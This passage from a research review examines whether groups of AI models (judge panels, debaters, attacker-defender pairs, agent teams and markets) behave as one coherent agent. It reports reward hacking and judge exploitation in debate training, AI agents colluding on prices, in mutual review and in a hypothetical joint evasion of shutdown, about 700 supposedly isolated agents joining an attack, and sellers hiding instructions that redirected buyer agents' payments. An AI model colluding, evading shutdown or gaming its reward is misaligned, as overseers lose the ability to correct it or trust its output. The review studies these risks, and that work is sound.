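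All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Kohli converts the correlation between the models' errors into a number of effective votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, this number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would help little, because the equivalent number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

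The errors could partly reflect disagreement among the annotators, since the most common answer to a disputed item may not be the only reasonable one, as Kohli acknowledges. But the number of effective votes was also about two on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right answers don't depend on a vote. The panel scored 92.7 per cent there, compared with a predicted 99.5 per cent, so it lost much less accuracy. Changing the prompts made little difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

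Choosing models from different developers barely helped either. On MNLI, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the votes, including weighting each judge by its accuracy, but no reliable method closed more than 11 per cent of the gap.

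Kohli measured accuracy and not cycles, but we can work out what correlation should do to cycles in two simple cases. In the first, all the judges are trying to find the same correct ranking of three options. Suppose each judge gets any given pair right with probability *p*, and its mistakes on different pairs are independent. Its answers form a cycle if it gets both neighbouring pairs right and the outer pair wrong, or both neighbouring pairs wrong and the outer pair right. The probability of this is

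*p*²(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.7, a single judge's answers form a cycle 21 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges would get each pair right by majority vote 90 per cent of the time, which lowers the chance of a cycle to 9 per cent. Nine judges that always make the same mistakes would still have a 21 per cent chance. So when judges share a goal, correlated errors reduce the coherence gained by adding more judges.

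In the second case, the judges have different goals and each judge's ranking is transitive. Three judges with independent random rankings have a 5.6 per cent chance of forming a cycle. If all three instead share a random ranking 39 per cent of the time, the correlation between their votes is 0.39. The chance of a cycle then falls to 3.4 per cent, because judges with the same ranking can't form one.

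Correlation between components can therefore make a composite more or less coherent, depending on why the components disagree. A developer would ideally want judges that share a goal but make mistakes independently. Kohli's results suggest that using models from several companies isn't enough to make their mistakes independent.

### One model that acts like a committee

In the planners' example, every component was coherent before the voting began, but language models may not be. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to choose repeatedly between pairs of items. Each of the four tasks had 50 items. In the two factual tasks, the models chose the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier joke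 or the person a runaway car should hit. The last task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human volunteers.

Researchers often assume that a model has one underlying ranking and that its inconsistent answers are random noise. The usual versions of this assumption imply that if a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that the models broke this rule more often than noise around any single ranking could explain, even when they looked separately at each wording of the question and each order of the two items.

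A model that picked A over C only 60 per cent of the time would break the rule, even though its majority choices would still be transitive. But Chawla and colleagues also found majority choices that formed cycles. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They propose that a model acts like a group of voters with different rankings, one of whom answers each question. The delivery firm would behave like this if it picked one of its planners at random for each comparison. Two thirds of the planners favour each step of the cycle, so three separate answers would form a cycle in one direction or the other with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3, even though no planner's own ranking contains one.

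Chawla and colleagues fitted a statistical model with up to five rankings, each with its own weight, item scores and probability of a random answer. They then tested it on pairs of items left out of the fitting. In most cases, it predicted the answers at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

The same method split the human answers to the car dilemmas into three rankings. One, with a weight of 59 per cent, generally favoured sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, generally favoured sparing doctors, executives and other people of high status. A single ranking would have hidden this disagreement. The answers from Gemma 4 31B, the newest and largest of the Gemma models, fitted just one ranking, which resembled the first human ranking.

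A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its fitted rankings but forty-first in the one with the most weight. None was close to Denver's actual place as the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. The model seems to have made stable errors about particular cities.

The evidence for several hidden rankings is weaker than the evidence against a single ranking. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one ranking, even though Chawla and colleagues had found significant inconsistency there too, so something other than a mixture of rankings must explain the inconsistency in those cases. They acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons together could look like a mixture of rankings. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered up to four rankings well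 but was less reliable with five, and two of the real fits used nearly all five.

They explicitly claim only that the models behave *as if* they had several rankings. They did not look for separate rankings inside the networks. In this report's terms, a language model could be a single component that merely resembles a committee, just as an agent with incomplete preferences need not contain subagents.

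### Comparing a panel with its members

None of these experiments compares how often a panel's choices form cycles with how often its members' choices do. Gordienko and colleagues came closer by treating performance measures as voters. Each measure gave a transitive ranking, but the majority sometimes did not. However, language models can make mistakes and choose inconsistently, unlike performance measures.

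A first test with language models could use the answers that Chawla and colleagues collected. Their seven models compared the same 50 items in each task, which gives 1,225 pairs and 19,600 trios. One could take the seven models' majority answer on each pair and compare the panel's *ζ* with each model's. A higher *ζ* for the panel would suggest that the models' mistakes partly cancel out, and a similar *ζ* would fit Kohli's finding that they share mistakes. If the panel's *ζ* were lower than every member's, voting would have made the whole less coherent than any of its parts.

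## Experiments with debaters and attacker-defender pairs

The models on a voting panel answer separately. In a debate, two models try to defeat each other and a judge decides who won.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries only to maximize its own chance of winning.

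In one example debate, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant, which keeps the debate short.

In a second example of debate, Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They divide it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, so the judge can catch a false total just by checking whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with optimal play, a judge who can do only fast computations can settle any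 question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

If Alice's count is false, Bob can always find the false half, but for ordinary questions and human judges, debate depends on the untested claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tried only a toy version, in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

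### The goals of the debaters and of the whole

Each debater's only goal is to win, so neither needs to aim for the truth. A human judge may want to be right, while an AI judge with fixed parameters gains nothing from a correct verdict. The designer hopes the contest will produce true verdicts.

If both debaters play optimally, one goal can still describe the pair. Suppose Alice gives an answer, Bob gives one reply, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. After Bob's most damaging reply, the judge accepts a right answer 70 per cent of the time and a wrong one 30 per cent, so Alice does best by giving a right answer. The pair acts like a single agent that looks for the answer most likely to be accepted after Bob's most damaging reply, much as the dispatcher minimized its worst expected loss against a fast thief.

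Now suppose long replies impress the judge so much that it accepts only 10 per cent of the answers they attack, whether right or wrong. The same goal still describes the pair, but Alice no longer gains anything by being right. The pair pursues the judge's approval under attack, which leads to the truth only if the judge's weaknesses don't prevent it.

An experimenter could test what such a pair pursues by changing what the judge rewards and checking whether the answers change to match. Most experiments instead measure how often the judge's verdict is right, which doesn't show whether the pair is coherent as a whole.

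### How accurate are the verdicts?

The first results with language models were mixed. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

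Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps when the judge can see everything. A proposer solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution unopposed. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones:

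| Debaters | Judge | Change in score from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues say this explanation is still a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. They also found no measurable benefit from further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement. Since the critic was free to agree with the proposer, the benefit looks more like that of a second opinion than of a contest.

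*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Part of the gain from debate could be due to chance, because a group that scores 41 per cent partly by guessing on questions with two answers will tend to move towards 50 per cent when it guesses again.

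Debate helped AI judges less reliably. When the judges' instructions supplied no belief about the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (a drop that could be due to chance), and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When Carro and colleagues did give Claude Sonnet 4 such a belief, debate made it slightly more accurate if the belief was true and less accurate if it was false, so debate mostly strengthened whatever the judge already thought.

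These experiments measured accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also has a result on consistency. In it, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Debate made their accuracy less dependent on the quality of a single adviser, but the result varied with which debater spoke first, especially for GPT-4o. Similarly, the planners' choice of route depended on the order of the votes.

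### What happens when the debaters learn

In most of these experiments, the debaters were instructed to argue but were not trained on whether they won or lost. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early exception. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both as a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and as a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the remainder, so the two always added up to 1.

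When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it learned to win approval for wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent.

The researchers also changed the components' stated goals. They told the solver to give wrong answers, and training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy. In the main experiment they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for winning, so it gradually stopped conceding and learned to quibble. The rewards therefore predicted the trained behaviour better than the instructions did. Comparing the two comes closer to testing goal pursuit than measuring accuracy alone. But a solver trained without a critic also learned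 to ignore the instruction to be wrong, so the result is better evidence about reward training than about the pair.

In another version, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge and told both sides to mislead it. The solver still learned to answer correctly, while the critic kept inventing errors. Peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions, though the judge made more mistakes. The whole system can therefore produce more true answers even while one of its parts tries to deceive.

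In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, because the judge, like the one in the earlier example, was biased towards long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

Irving and colleagues worried that training might be unstable because debaters could learn honesty, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to a dishonest opponent. Kenton and colleagues tested for this by pitting each role, solver and critic, against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Later versions of the solver did better against a fixed critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and later versions of the critic did better against a fixed solver until about 25 per cent. Neither improved consistently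 after that, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

This is better evidence of settling than a steady win rate would be. In the dispatcher's game, the chance of a meeting varies with *xy*. If we hold the thief's *y* fixed, the dispatcher's training changes *xy* at rate −*y*², so the dispatcher keeps improving against its current opponent even while the pair cycles, and so does the thief. A pair that cycled widely would therefore show this kind of progress throughout training. Noise could still hide the progress from a small or slow cycle.

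### Discussion before a vote

Other designs have no judge. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and finally vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from that of voting, using five copies of a small model and seven benchmarks. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
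| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best discussion method, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Same method, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |

For Qwen, most of voting's lead over two rounds of discussion comes from a set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99 per cent and discussion 76 per cent. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, chooses answers in proportion to the tallies, and adds the answers it sees from others. Suppose an agent's tallies are 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. It then sees five answers, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. On average it adds 3 to the first tally and 2 to the second, which gives 9 and 6, or 60 per cent again. In any one discussion the agent's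 belief in the right answer may rise or fall, but the expected change is zero, which makes the belief what mathematicians call a martingale.

Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If discussion brings all five to the same answer without changing each agent's average accuracy, the group is right only 60 per cent of the time. Although its members agree more within each discussion, the group's answers vary more between repeated discussions because it gives the right answer less reliably.

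The model counts answers and leaves out the reasons given for them. Discussion could improve accuracy if good reasons were more persuasive than bad ones. Choi and colleagues got better results when they changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence.

To study who persuades whom, Carro and colleagues formed panels of AI judges, gave some members true beliefs and others false ones, and let them discuss a debate they had read. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority members changed their answer 25 per cent of the time and majority members 8 per cent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent, and discussion lowered the panel's accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent.

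In panels of seven that drew on different models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent, and members in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer more often than members in a correct minority abandoned it. This is compatible with Kohli's finding that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, because Carro and colleagues planted false beliefs in only some of the judges, so there were always others who could correct them. Discussion can't help in that way with a mistake that every member makes.

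Both experiments measured accuracy, and Carro and colleagues also measured conformity. Neither experiment included a panel comparing three or more options in pairs, so we don't know whether discussion makes cycles rarer.

### Attackers and defenders

Developers also train models in pairs to make them safer. An attacker writes requests meant to draw out a harmful answer, and a defender tries to answer safely without refusing harmless requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one network to play both parts, with another model as referee. So a single network can contain two components with opposed goals, and its instructions determine which goal it pursues.

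They prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum version of this game, the defender responds safely to every possible request, as scored by the referee. A refusal always scores zero, so the defender can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing. If some request produced a negative score, the attacker could switch to it and push the defender's score below zero, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

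In practice the defenders improved a great deal but remained vulnerable. On one set of adversarial requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74 per cent of the time before training, 51 per cent after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37 per cent after joint training. But joint training also made Llama3.1-8B comply with fewer harmless requests (94 per cent of one set, down from 98 per cent) and do worse on a test of following instructions.

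During joint training, the defender started badly but steadily improved, and the attacker succeeded less often. Training together also kept each side from specializing too narrowly. A defender that faced only fixed attacks soon became almost perfect against them but did less well against new ones. An attacker that faced a fixed defender increasingly repeated itself, using a single approach 86 per cent of the time, whereas the jointly trained attacker never used one approach in more than 30 per cent of its attempts.

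A steady trend looks different from the cycling of the dispatcher and the thief, but Liu and colleagues plot averages over three runs, which could hide cycles that peak at different times in different runs. In addition, their tests measure safety and usefulness, not whether the pair has a common objective.

The game they actually used is not quite zero-sum. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping the intent of the original request, which doesn't lower the defender's reward. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains the attacker and defender as separate models, argues that such games are inherently not zero-sum because the two sides' aims aren't exact opposites. If so, the equilibrium guarantee no longer follows, and the two sides may be able to gain together.

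### Would rival systems join forces?

Some researchers see the lack of a common goal as a safeguard. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a utility function. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints part of that report with comments from 2025, he describes an organization in which some systems compete to propose plans, others criticize the plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out limited tasks or monitor the results. He argues that neither the parts nor the whole would be a single superintelligent agent.

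The usual objection is that such systems would collude, and Drexler lists conditions that make this easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that works even if some refuse | A plan that fails unless all take part |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels |
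| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden from others |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No such shared knowledge |

He thinks designers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. For instance, diverse critics catch more errors, and any one of them could expose a deception.

The objection is still serious, because systems can gain from cooperating without sharing a goal. Suppose two rivals each want sole control of some resource, and both expect people to shut them down unless they cooperate. Each would rather evade the shutdown together and toss a coin for the resource than certainly get nothing. Their interests conflict only over who wins the toss. Collusion would help them as the contract helped John and David, by removing a conflict that harmed them both.

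In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver's and critic's rewards add up to 1, so one can gain reward only if the other loses it. This protects the designer from collusion only as long as the solver and critic care about nothing except reward. Two copies of one model also meet two of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, because they are few and similar. His case that collusion can be avoided is stronger for large and varied groups than for a debate between two copies.

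Recent experiments test some of these conditions on a small scale. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), language models acted as rival sellers who set prices over 300 rounds, beginning with the belief that prices should be near the competitive level. Even a model with 7 billion parameters produced tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Random noise did not reduce the collusion and may have made it worse. Drexler lists repeated, visible decisions among the conditions that favour collusion, and in this setting they seem to have been enough without free communication.

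Diversity helped less than he expected. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), also about pricing, reports that mixing different models does not reliably disrupt collusion. It also describes a study in which an enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

*Colosseum* (2026) focused on communication, giving two agents in a larger cooperative group a private channel. When the instructions told the pair to collude, 79 per cent of the models gained some advantage for the pair over a control with only a public channel. Without such instructions, 58 per cent did. The second result is weak evidence, because the measure counted any advantage above zero, and about half the models would show one by chance. A separate judge found signs of collusion in 79 per cent of models with the instructions and 11 per cent without them.

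Collusion may also persist after the incentive for it disappears or one partner is replaced. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied this in pairs of agents that judged each other's work and could agree to approve it without a proper check. The agents ran on small models current in autumn 2026, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

By Jørgensen and colleagues' standard, sellers who keep prices high together count as a single monopolist maximizing joint profit only if they also respond as a monopolist would when costs or demand change. Each seller might keep its price high only because it has learned that undercutting the others lowers its own profit. In that case, the group might stop acting as one as soon as conditions changed.

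## Groups of agents in use, and a survey of organizations

In the pricing experiments, each seller pursued its own profit. More often, developers give several language-model agents a single task to work on together. These agents nominally share a goal, but a group of them can still do worse than one agent alone.

### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most groups had no more than four members, normally all running on the same model. Kim and colleagues organized them in four ways:

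- No contact: each agent works alone, and a program joins the answers together without comparing them.
- Equals: the agents discuss the task over several rounds and then agree on an answer.
- Planner: one agent divides up the task, checks the others' work and combines it.
- Mixed: there is a planner, but the other agents can also talk to each other.

Single agents and groups had the same tools and the same total computing budget, so each member of a group could do less work than an agent on its own. Single agents succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.7 per cent for groups of equals, 46.3 for groups with a planner, 45.2 for mixed groups and 37.0 for groups whose members had no contact with each other.

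These averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | One agent | Equals | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into parts, since one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news about it and a third studies its operations. Crafting doesn't divide this way. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A group with a planner assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see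 the inventory. Messages about those two jobs still used up the group's budget.

Neither groups of equals nor groups with a planner did consistently better. Equals did better at office work, web research and crafting, and groups with a planner did slightly better at the other two tasks in the table. On the sixth task, running a computer from the command line, a planner lowered the success rate from 34.4 to 27.8 per cent. A planner's ability seemed to matter less than its workers' ability. In web research with Anthropic's models, strong workers with a weak planner succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when the planner was strong too.

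The groups whose agents had no contact with each other did badly partly because nobody compared their answers. Without the averaging that Hägele and colleagues used in their ensemble, one agent's mistake could pass straight into the final result. Kim and colleagues report that these groups amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with a planner. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of failed tasks rose much less, from 53.4 per cent for single agents to 63.0 per cent for groups without contact, a factor of 1.18.

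Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The table mostly fits this rule, as do 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task they checked for software repair and the command line. However, results from the same kind of task are not independent, and there were only six kinds of task. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the statistical term behind the threshold was no longer significant. If the rule is right, groups will help with fewer tasks as single agents improve.

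Larger groups also spend more of their effort on communication. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, groups of equals took 26.1, and mixed groups took 44.3. A curve fitted to these averages predicts about 157 turns for a group of ten, although that is well beyond the group sizes in the main experiment. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

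*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit for groups of agents that build applications. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Each agent used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in groups of about eight. In larger groups each agent used more, and the group's total kept rising. Token use measures the resources the work takes, so these results don't show which group size produces the best software.

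*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which single agents often matched or beat groups with the same tools and information, at much lower cost.

### Poor coordination or different goals?

A group can fail because its members communicate badly or because they have different goals. Suppose two of the delivery firm's planners both minimize driving time. One receives a report that a bridge has closed but doesn't pass it on, and the other sends a van there. A rule that made them share such reports would help both planners meet their goal. But the time planner and the fuel planner could share all their information and still differ on whether to use the motorway.

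*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that fail "competently", by pursuing their own goals in ways that cause trouble for the group.

Most recorded failures look like the incompetent kind. In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published a catalogue of failures in groups of language-model agents. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records of runs from seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their breakdown for a set of just over 200 records:

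| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor specification of the task or the agents' roles | 41.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% |
| Poor checking of results | 21.3% |

The examples of "misalignment" in *LumiMAS* (2025) are agents that restart a conversation and lose track of it, drift away from the task, withhold information, ignore what others tell them, or act against their own reasoning. An agent with a conflicting goal might do any of these things, but so might a forgetful agent that shares the group's goal. Some summaries of the catalogue list conflicting objectives under this heading, as the name suggests, but we can't tell from the catalogue how many of these failures came from conflicting goals.

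Coordination is still hard to improve. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, with five frameworks and 150 tasks, in which clearer roles and better management of the agents were not enough. Cemri and colleagues also doubt that better models will be enough, because capable members can fail badly in a flawed organization. Rich and Liu thought this half of the independence thesis needed no special explanation.

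We also need to know how often the same lapses occur in groups that succeed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer catalogue but covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignore each other just as often in successful discussions, ignoring each other may not be why groups fail.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents and groups on a measure closer to coherence, the rate of logical contradictions, where an agent claims that something is both true and false or draws a conclusion that conflicts with its own premises. The rate was 12.3 to 18.7 per cent for single agents, 16.8 per cent for groups whose members did not communicate, 11.5 per cent for groups of equals and 9.1 per cent for groups with a planner. Groups that communicated contradicted themselves less than single agents, even though they succeeded about as often.

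Communication also created new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Their rate was 1.8 per cent in groups with a planner, 3.2 per cent in groups of equals and 12.4 per cent in mixed groups, which had the most complicated rules.

Even a group that never contradicts itself may not be pursuing a single goal. Kim and colleagues' results can't show whether the groups they studied were doing so, because they measured how often groups completed fixed tasks, without the changes that Jørgensen and colleagues' test requires.

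### A market of AI buyers and sellers

Agents that act for different people have different goals by design. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The smaller version had 33 buyers and 99 sellers, and the larger had 100 buyers and 300 sellers. Nobody directed the market as a whole. Buyers searched for sellers and exchanged messages with them, sellers made offers, and buyers chose which to accept.

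In one version, each buyer wanted certain dishes from a restaurant that also had certain amenities, such as parking. A complete order was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and an incomplete one was worth nothing. Suppose the average price is $15 and a restaurant charges $12. A buyer who needs parking gains 2 × 15 − 12 = $18 if the restaurant has it and loses $12 if it doesn't.

When the buyers automatically received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, although the leading models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

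In the larger restaurant market, lengthening the list of search results from three businesses to a hundred reduced the buyers' total gain by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is that the buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received. They accepted it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads buyers to contact more unsuitable sellers, so the first offer is more likely to be bad.

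Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to the agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives. The design supports this, because each buyer wanted a different order and had little reason to compete with the others. Total gain was highest when every buyer chose well. The experiment doesn't test whether a single agent shopping for everyone would have made fewer mistakes.

Someone who treated the market as a single agent could still wrongly conclude from the payments that it valued quick replies, although no buyer had been told to value them. In Jerison's markets, the representative agent's preferences conflicted with those of the traders, even though each trader chose perfectly by their own standards. Here the apparent goal comes from a mistake that most buyers share. If sellers learned about this mistake, they could gain more by replying faster than by improving their food, but Bansal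 and colleagues' agents did not learn from one round to the next.

A business that hid instructions to the buyers' agents in its own description often received all the payments from GPT-4o and two smaller models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely resisted this and every other form of manipulation in the experiment.

### Agents that were supposed to stay separate

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the designers decided which agents could communicate, and the analysis assumes that the agents communicated only as permitted. That assumption can fail. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation joined a common attack in July 2026.

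A developer who assumes that agents act independently will greatly underestimate this kind of risk. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a 50 per cent chance of joining an attack, the number joining would usually be between about 565 and 635. The chance of 700 or more joining would be less than one in a hundred million, and even smaller if each agent were less likely to join.

Agents can also act alike without contact. Copies of one model that face the same situation may make the same choice, as Kohli's judges made the same mistakes. To treat a group's members as separate, a developer has to check that they can't communicate and that their choices aren't strongly correlated for other reasons.

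The incident also suggests that having many agents, one of Drexler's conditions for making collusion harder, offers little protection if his other conditions fail. But we can't infer from a single case how often agents will act together, or that the 700 agents had become one agent with a fixed goal. They acted together once, and about 500 others did not take part.

### How coherent do organizations look?

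Companies and governments are much older examples of wholes made of goal-directed parts. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher who later worked on *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran a small survey that compared them with people, animals and AI models. He recruited 14 researchers he knew, one of whom took two roles. Four listed 60 entities in total, five sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis that more intelligent entities are less coherent.

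The rankings fitted the hypothesis. Within each category (living creatures, AI models and organizations), those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. At the same level of intelligence, AI models ranked far below living creatures for coherence.

The comparison between categories was more favourable to organizations. Sohl-Dickstein thought corporations might really be smarter or more coherent than individual people, because their internal rules could direct many people towards one goal more consistently than a person manages alone. If so, he added, AI developers might do better to build frameworks for many models to work together than to make each model more powerful. Kim and colleagues' results only partly support this, since their groups of agents helped a great deal with financial analysis but not on average.

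He also warned that the judges may not have known how to compare such different things. At least one of them ranked every organization above every individual for intelligence, simply because organizations are made of people. It is also unclear what they were ranking when they judged coherence. They broadly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the instructions asked several questions at once:

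- How well can we explain the entity's behaviour as maximizing one fixed utility function?
- How consistent are its goals?
- How far does it avoid undermining itself?

A company could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, when the delivery firm's votes formed a cycle, its vans still took the coast road every day.

The judges may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a crow and a sea anemone might be equally coherent, even though we understand fewer of the crow's actions. The same could be true of a large company, whose decisions often depend on reasons that outsiders never see. All the judges had similar scientific backgrounds, and he describes the survey as a pilot whose results are only suggestive.

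The most serious gap for composites is that nobody compared an organization with its own members. The individuals on the list were well-known people, not employees of the ranked organizations. Even if the judges were right that companies are more coherent than famous people, a particular company could still be less coherent than the people who run it.

Hägele and colleagues include the survey in their paper, where they reverse the coherence ranks and call the result error-incoherence. But the paper's other experiments measured errors and repeated runs, which the survey's judges did not, so the survey can't confirm the results for language models.

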